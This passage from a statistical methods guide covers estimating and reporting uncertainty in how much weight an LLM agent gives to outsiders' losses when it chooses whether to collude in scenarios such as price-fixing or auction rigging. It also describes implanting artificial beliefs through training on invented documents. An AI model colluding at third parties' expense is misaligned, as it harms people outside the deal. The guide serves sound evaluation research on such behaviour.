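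Dividing w by its delta-method standard error gives a different answer. The p-value is 0.11 when the standard error of β_own is 0.10 and 0.24 when it is 0.30. Greater uncertainty about the agent's response to its own payoff makes it look less likely that the agent responds to the outsider's payoff, although that uncertainty has no bearing on whether it does.

The interval from −0.04 to 0.51 contains both zero, which would mean the agent is indifferent to outsiders, and 1/3, the weight at which an agent with v = 0 stops preferring to collude in the running example. A p-value of 0.10 therefore doesn't establish indifference. The experiment was also likely to miss a real effect. If the true β_out were 0.10, a study with a standard error of 0.06 would fail to reject zero about 62% of the time. Reducing that rate to 20% would take nearly three times as many answers.

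To support a claim of indifference, the researcher has to reject every weight large enough to matter. An equivalence test does this with a range fixed in advance, say −0.1 to 0.1. The data support the claim if one-sided tests at the 5% level reject both w ≥ 0.1 and w ≤ −0.1. In terms of the coefficients, the tests have to show that β_out − 0.1β_own is below zero and that β_out + 0.1β_own is above zero. Both can be true only if β_own is positive, so passing the equivalence test also establishes that the agent puts positive weight on its own payoff.

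The example fails the equivalence test because the estimate of 0.20 is outside the range. If β_out were instead 0.01 with a standard error of 0.015, and β_own were 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, the two combinations would be 2.2 standard errors below zero and 3.3 above it. Both exceed the one-sided threshold of 1.64, so the researcher could conclude that w is between −0.1 and 0.1. If the standard error on β_own were 0.30, the first combination would be only 1.2 standard errors below zero, and the test would fail. Unlike a test of w = 0, an equivalence test depends on how precisely β_own is estimated.

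The range should depend on the deals the agent might face. An agent with v = 0 and w = 0.1 turns down any deal in which outsiders would lose more than ten times what the agent gains, whereas one with v = 0 and w = 0 turns down none. If outsiders would lose two or three times the agent's gain, both agents prefer to collude, so a range of ±0.1 is narrow enough. If outsiders could lose a hundred times the agent's gain, a weight of 0.02 would be enough to change the agent's preference, so the range would have to be narrower than ±0.02.

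## Uncertainty across prompts, items and model specifications

A confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.21 for w can be right for repeating the study with the same prompts but far too narrow for repeating it with new ones. The researcher therefore has to decide first which population the claim is about.

| Claim about w | What a repetition would change | What the study needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On this prompt | The sampled answers | Repeated answers, or logit scores |
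| Under all reasonable wordings | Wording, layout and labels | Many prompt variants |
| In all similar games | The story, the parties and the payoffs | Many scenarios |
| For other versions of the model | The training | Several versions |

Reading the logit scores removes the sampling error in the answers but no other source of uncertainty. If the scores give w = 0.20 under one wording and 0.35 under another, both figures are exact, but w under a third wording is still uncertain.

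The choice of items adds uncertainty even when the chooser is perfectly consistent. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which number they preferred in each of 200 pairs. They also simulated three choosers, each following a fixed random ranking. The rankings ignored size, but the choosers picked the larger number in 48%, 55% and 41% of the pairs. The language models picked it in 70% to 79%, too far from half for the choice of pairs to explain.

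*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two of these populations for test scores. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

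Variation across model versions is harder to account for, because a study of one model samples only one version. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats items and prompt variants as random samples but the model as fixed, because researchers choose models deliberately. Under this approach, an interval for w applies only to the version tested, so a new version needs a new measurement.

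### What 1,000 answers are worth

Suppose a researcher writes 20 variants of one menu and collects 50 answers to each. Overall, the agent colludes in 69% of the answers, but the rate differs between variants. The same wording affects both of any two answers to one variant, so the second adds less information than an answer to a new variant would.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between variants. A value of 0.2 here means that the variants' collusion rates have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. With V variants and m answers to each, the effective sample size for the average rate is

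$$n_{eff} = \frac{Vm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 20 variants, 50 answers each and ρ = 0.2, this gives 1,000/10.8, or about 93 independent answers. The standard error of the collusion rate is 4.8 percentage points, compared with the 1.5 that the usual formula gives for 1,000 answers. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches V/ρ, which is 100, so collecting more answers per variant would add almost nothing. Spreading the same 1,000 answers over more variants would reduce the standard error much more.

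| Variants | Answers to each | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 200 | 25 |
| 20 | 50 | 93 |
| 100 | 10 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

These figures apply to an average collusion rate. The corresponding figures for w depend on how much w varies between variants. A wording that raises collusion equally on every menu changes the average rate a lot, but it need not change w if the menus vary the agent's own gain enough to estimate that shift separately from w.

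Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same kind of limit for test questions. If the chance of a correct answer is uniformly distributed across questions, sampling more answers per question can reduce the variance of the average score by at most two-thirds, and six answers per question reduce it by five-ninths. Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid the limit. In Miller's true-or-false example, a temperature of zero eliminates the variation between answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions.

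Resampling is still worthwhile when answers are very noisy. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that noise in the answers usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question made small differences between models much easier to detect.

Intervals that ignore differences between judges and prompt wordings become less reliable as the data grow. Messing showed this with 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. Three AI judges scored each contest under five wordings, and the target was the average over all of them. Intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 contests, but contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. Intervals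 that allowed for differences between judges and wordings contained the target at least 95% of the time.

### Clustered standard errors

The simplest correction treats each variant as a cluster and lets the answers within it be correlated in any way. With equal numbers of answers, the clustered standard error of an average is

$$SE = \frac{1}{V}\sqrt{\sum_j (\bar y_j - \bar y)^2},$$

where ȳ_j is the average for variant j and ȳ is the overall average. The number of answers per variant no longer appears directly. For w, logit software can calculate a clustered covariance matrix of the coefficients, which replaces the ordinary one in Fieller's method.

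Miller found that correcting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, so the naive analysis overstated the effective sample size about ninefold. The multiplier was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in many languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements the calculation for tables of test items.

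Clustered standard errors work poorly with few clusters, because the spread between variants is estimated from only a handful of averages. If the averages are normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors on either side covers the true value only about 85% of the time with five variants, and 93% with 20. Dividing by √(V(V − 1)) instead of V and using the t distribution corrects the coverage in this simple case. The t distribution replaces 1.96 with 2.78 for five variants and 2.09 for 20.

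Researchers also have to choose what to cluster by. Blumer and colleagues collected 20,000 comparisons per model in each domain, from 200 pairs, 50 wordings and both orders, but averaged them into one win rate per pair and used 200 as the sample size. They call the resulting p-values conservative, which is true compared with counting all 20,000 answers, but each item appears in two pairs, so the pairs aren't fully independent. The test also treats the 50 wordings as fixed. A language model generated all of them by paraphrasing one question, so they may be more alike than questions written by 50 different researchers.

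### Resampling variants and items

The bootstrap can also account for differences in wording if the researcher resamples whole variants. In each round, the researcher draws 20 times with replacement from the 20 variants and includes every answer to each variant drawn, so a variant drawn twice counts twice. Resampling single answers would keep all 20 wordings in every round and miss the variation between them. With five variants there are only 126 different resamples, so this bootstrap has the same weakness as clustered errors.

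Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) resampled items in a study of preferences in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. Researchers sometimes give a model an artificial belief by training it on invented documents, which can make its other preferences less consistent. Nutter and colleagues tried to limit this damage by grafting, which means training on the documents before the model's instruction training and then adding the resulting weight change to the finished model.

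They measured the damage by fitting a Thurstonian model with equal variances to 12,500 comparisons between 500 concepts. Their measure, decisiveness, is the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one concept over the other. It is 0% if every choice is a coin flip and 100% if every choice is certain. Qwen3-14B's decisiveness was 65.3% originally, 33.4% after ordinary training on the documents and 44.5% after grafting.

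Nutter and colleagues put intervals around such differences by drawing 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the items. For each resample, they refitted the utilities to the comparisons among the drawn items and recalculated decisiveness. They used the same resamples for the models they were comparing, which removes variation that affects both models equally.

Nutter and colleagues' list of what their intervals leave out is a good model for other studies. The intervals are conditional on the comparisons the algorithm selected, treat the items as exchangeable, and aren't adjusted for the number of intervals reported. They also don't correct for order effects or measure how results would differ if the models were retrained. Nutter and colleagues checked retraining separately for one artificial behaviour. Across three training runs, grafting's advantage in separating real things from made-up ones stayed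 between 37 and 44 percentage points.

To estimate uncertainty in w, it is better to resample scenarios, such as price-fixing, dumping waste or rigging an auction, than to resample menus. Each resampled scenario should keep all its menus. A researcher chooses the payoffs to separate w from v, so they aren't a random sample, and a resample that omitted the key menu could make the weights impossible to estimate. If the claim covers new wordings as well as new scenarios, the bootstrap has to resample wordings too.

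### A hierarchical model

Clustering only corrects the standard error, while a hierarchical model describes how variants differ by giving each one its own parameters and estimating the distribution those parameters come from. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) draws this contrast between Miller's variance correction and HiBayES, a hierarchical Bayesian framework that the UK AI Security Institute describes for evaluation data with several levels.

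For menu i under variant j, the log-odds of colluding at τ = 1 could be

$$\kappa_j\,(a_i + v_j b_i + w_j c_i) + \delta_j z,$$

where κ_j is the variant's scale and δ_j its order bias, with z equal to 1 when "collude" comes first and −1 when it comes second. The weights w_j follow a normal distribution with mean w̄ and standard deviation σ_w, and the other parameters have distributions of their own.

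Each variant needs its own scale because wordings that produce decisive choices would otherwise dominate the estimate. Suppose v = 0, with κ = 2 and w = 0.1 for half the variants and κ = 0.25 and w = 0.3 for the other half. The average weight is 0.2, but a single regression on all the logit scores gives 0.12.

The hierarchical model also separates real differences between variants from sampling noise. If w were identical under every wording but each estimate had a standard error of 0.05, the estimates would still differ by about that much. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one output per prompt confuse sampling noise with prompt effects and can overestimate the effect of the prompt. The hierarchical model pulls estimates towards the average, and pulls noisier ones more strongly. When w̄ = 0.2 and σ_w = 0.15,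 an estimate of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.15 moves halfway, to 0.35, but with a standard error of 0.05 it moves only to 0.47.

σ_w is hard to estimate from only a few variants. With 20 precisely measured variants and an observed standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for σ_w is 0.11 to 0.22. With three variants, the interval would run from about half the observed standard deviation to about six times it. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which uses three families of prompts, allows for this uncertainty by drawing the variance components from their posterior distribution instead of treating the estimates as exact.

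### The average weight and the next prompt

Suppose the 20 measured weights have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.15, with negligible sampling error. The standard error of the mean is 0.15/√20, or 0.034, and the 95% confidence interval for the average w over all such wordings is 0.13 to 0.27.

A company that deploys the agent will use a particular prompt, so it needs a prediction interval for w under one new wording:

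$$\bar w \pm t\,\sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_w^2/V}.$$

With t = 2.09, this gives −0.12 to 0.52. Quadrupling the variants to 80 would halve the confidence interval but barely change the prediction interval, because new wordings would still differ from one another.

The two intervals support different conclusions about collusion. With v = 0, the agent in the running example prefers to collude when w is below 1/3. The whole confidence interval for the average weight is below that threshold, so an agent with the average weight would prefer to collude. But if the weights are normally distributed, about one in five new wordings would give a w above 1/3, making the agent prefer to compete, and one in ten would give a negative w. These shares depend much more on the normal assumption than the interval for the average does, so it is worth plotting the 20 estimates to see whether they fall into separate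 groups.

The prediction also depends on which wordings count as reasonable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and that wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, because it changed the answer format. Without that instruction, many replies were cut off, and counting them as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. A study of w needs a similar rule for excluding wordings. The small effect of the other four wordings on MMLU doesn't imply that w will be stable, because MMLU questions have correct answers.

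A comparison of two models should use the same variants for both and analyse the difference in w within each variant, as Miller and Wang recommend for test scores. If each model's w has a standard deviation of 0.15 across variants and the two models' weights have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.047 to 0.034.

### Uncertainty about the statistical model

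All these intervals assume that the equation for the log-odds is right. Suppose an agent that stands to gain 4 colludes 83% of the time when the outsider loses 4 and 69% of the time when the outsider loses 12. With v = 0, each of the following models reproduces both rates exactly.

| Model | Estimated w | Predicted collusion at a loss of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | 0.20 | 12% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.20 | 13% |
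| Logit with a lapse rate of 10% | 0.21 | 11% |
| Concern grows with the square root of the loss | 0.23 at a loss of 12 | 32% |
| Half the answers ignore the outsider | 0.17 on average | 44% |

The choice between logit and Gaussian noise makes little difference here, and so does the treatment of lapses. The assumptions that concern is linear and that one weight describes every answer affect w only modestly, but they change the predicted rate of collusion on the most harmful deal by a factor of nearly four.

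The easiest way to report this is as a range, with w between 0.17 and 0.23 and the collusion rate between 11% and 44%. Messing recommends the same for deliberate choices such as the model and the temperature, with the results reported as a sensitivity analysis next to the main estimate. A range has no probability attached to it, though, and it depends on which models the researcher thought to include.

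Averaging by predictive performance gives more weight to models that better predict choices left out of the fit. This works when the models make different predictions about those choices. It wouldn't help with new wordings of the same two menus, because all five models predict the same rates there. The models would then get equal weight, and their average would be a collusion rate of 22% at a loss of 40, which none of them predicts. If researchers do average, it is better to average predicted choice rates than estimates of w, since w means something slightly different in each model.

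Bounds rely on fewer assumptions. If the agent colludes less often as the outsider's loss grows, its rate at a loss of 40 is between 0% and 69%. If w is constant and the noise is symmetric, an agent that colludes more than half the time at a loss of 12 must have a w below 1/3. These bounds are hard to dispute but often too wide to be useful. A third menu with a loss of 40 would narrow them. If the agent colluded 12% of the time on that menu, w would have to be between 0.10 and 1/3.

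The researcher should name the main model and the alternatives before collecting data. Messing cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues, which found that someone free to choose the language model and prompt could have reversed the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects.

### Reporting the estimate

A researcher can report w by stating the population, showing how much each source of error contributes, and then giving a separate interval for each claim that readers might want to make. For the running example, suppose the researcher writes ten scenarios, words each in the same 20 ways, and collects 100 answers to each of the two menus in all 200 combinations, half in each order. That takes 40,000 answers. If order bias is small, w has a standard error of about 0.05 within each combination. A hierarchical model with terms for wording, scenario and their combination might then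 give an average w of 0.20 and these components:

| Source of error | Standard deviation of w | Averaged over | Contribution to standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled answers | 0.05 | 200 combinations | 0.004 |
| Wording | 0.15 | 20 wordings | 0.034 |
| Scenario | 0.10 | 10 scenarios | 0.032 |
| Wording and scenario together | 0.10 | 200 combinations | 0.007 |

The variances add, so the combined standard error is 0.047. Each claim about w uses only the components that a repetition would change.

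| Claim | 95% interval for w |
| --- | --- |
| Average over these 200 combinations | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Average over all reasonable wordings of these scenarios | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Average over all reasonable wordings and similar scenarios | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| One new wording of one new scenario | about −0.2 to 0.6 |

Based on these components, doubling the number of answers per combination would leave the standard error at 0.047, but spreading the original total of 40,000 answers across 40 wordings, with 50 answers per menu, would reduce it to 0.040.

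The report should also state the model version, the temperature, whether the model reasoned before answering, the average order bias, and the partner weight or the reason for setting it to zero. It should give the effect of the choice of statistical model on a separate line, because testing more prompt wordings doesn't reduce it. Here, the estimates range from 0.17 to 0.23 for w and from 11% to 44% for collusion at a loss of 40. If the agent might face deals that harmful, the researcher should add a menu with that loss before collecting more answers to the other two menus.
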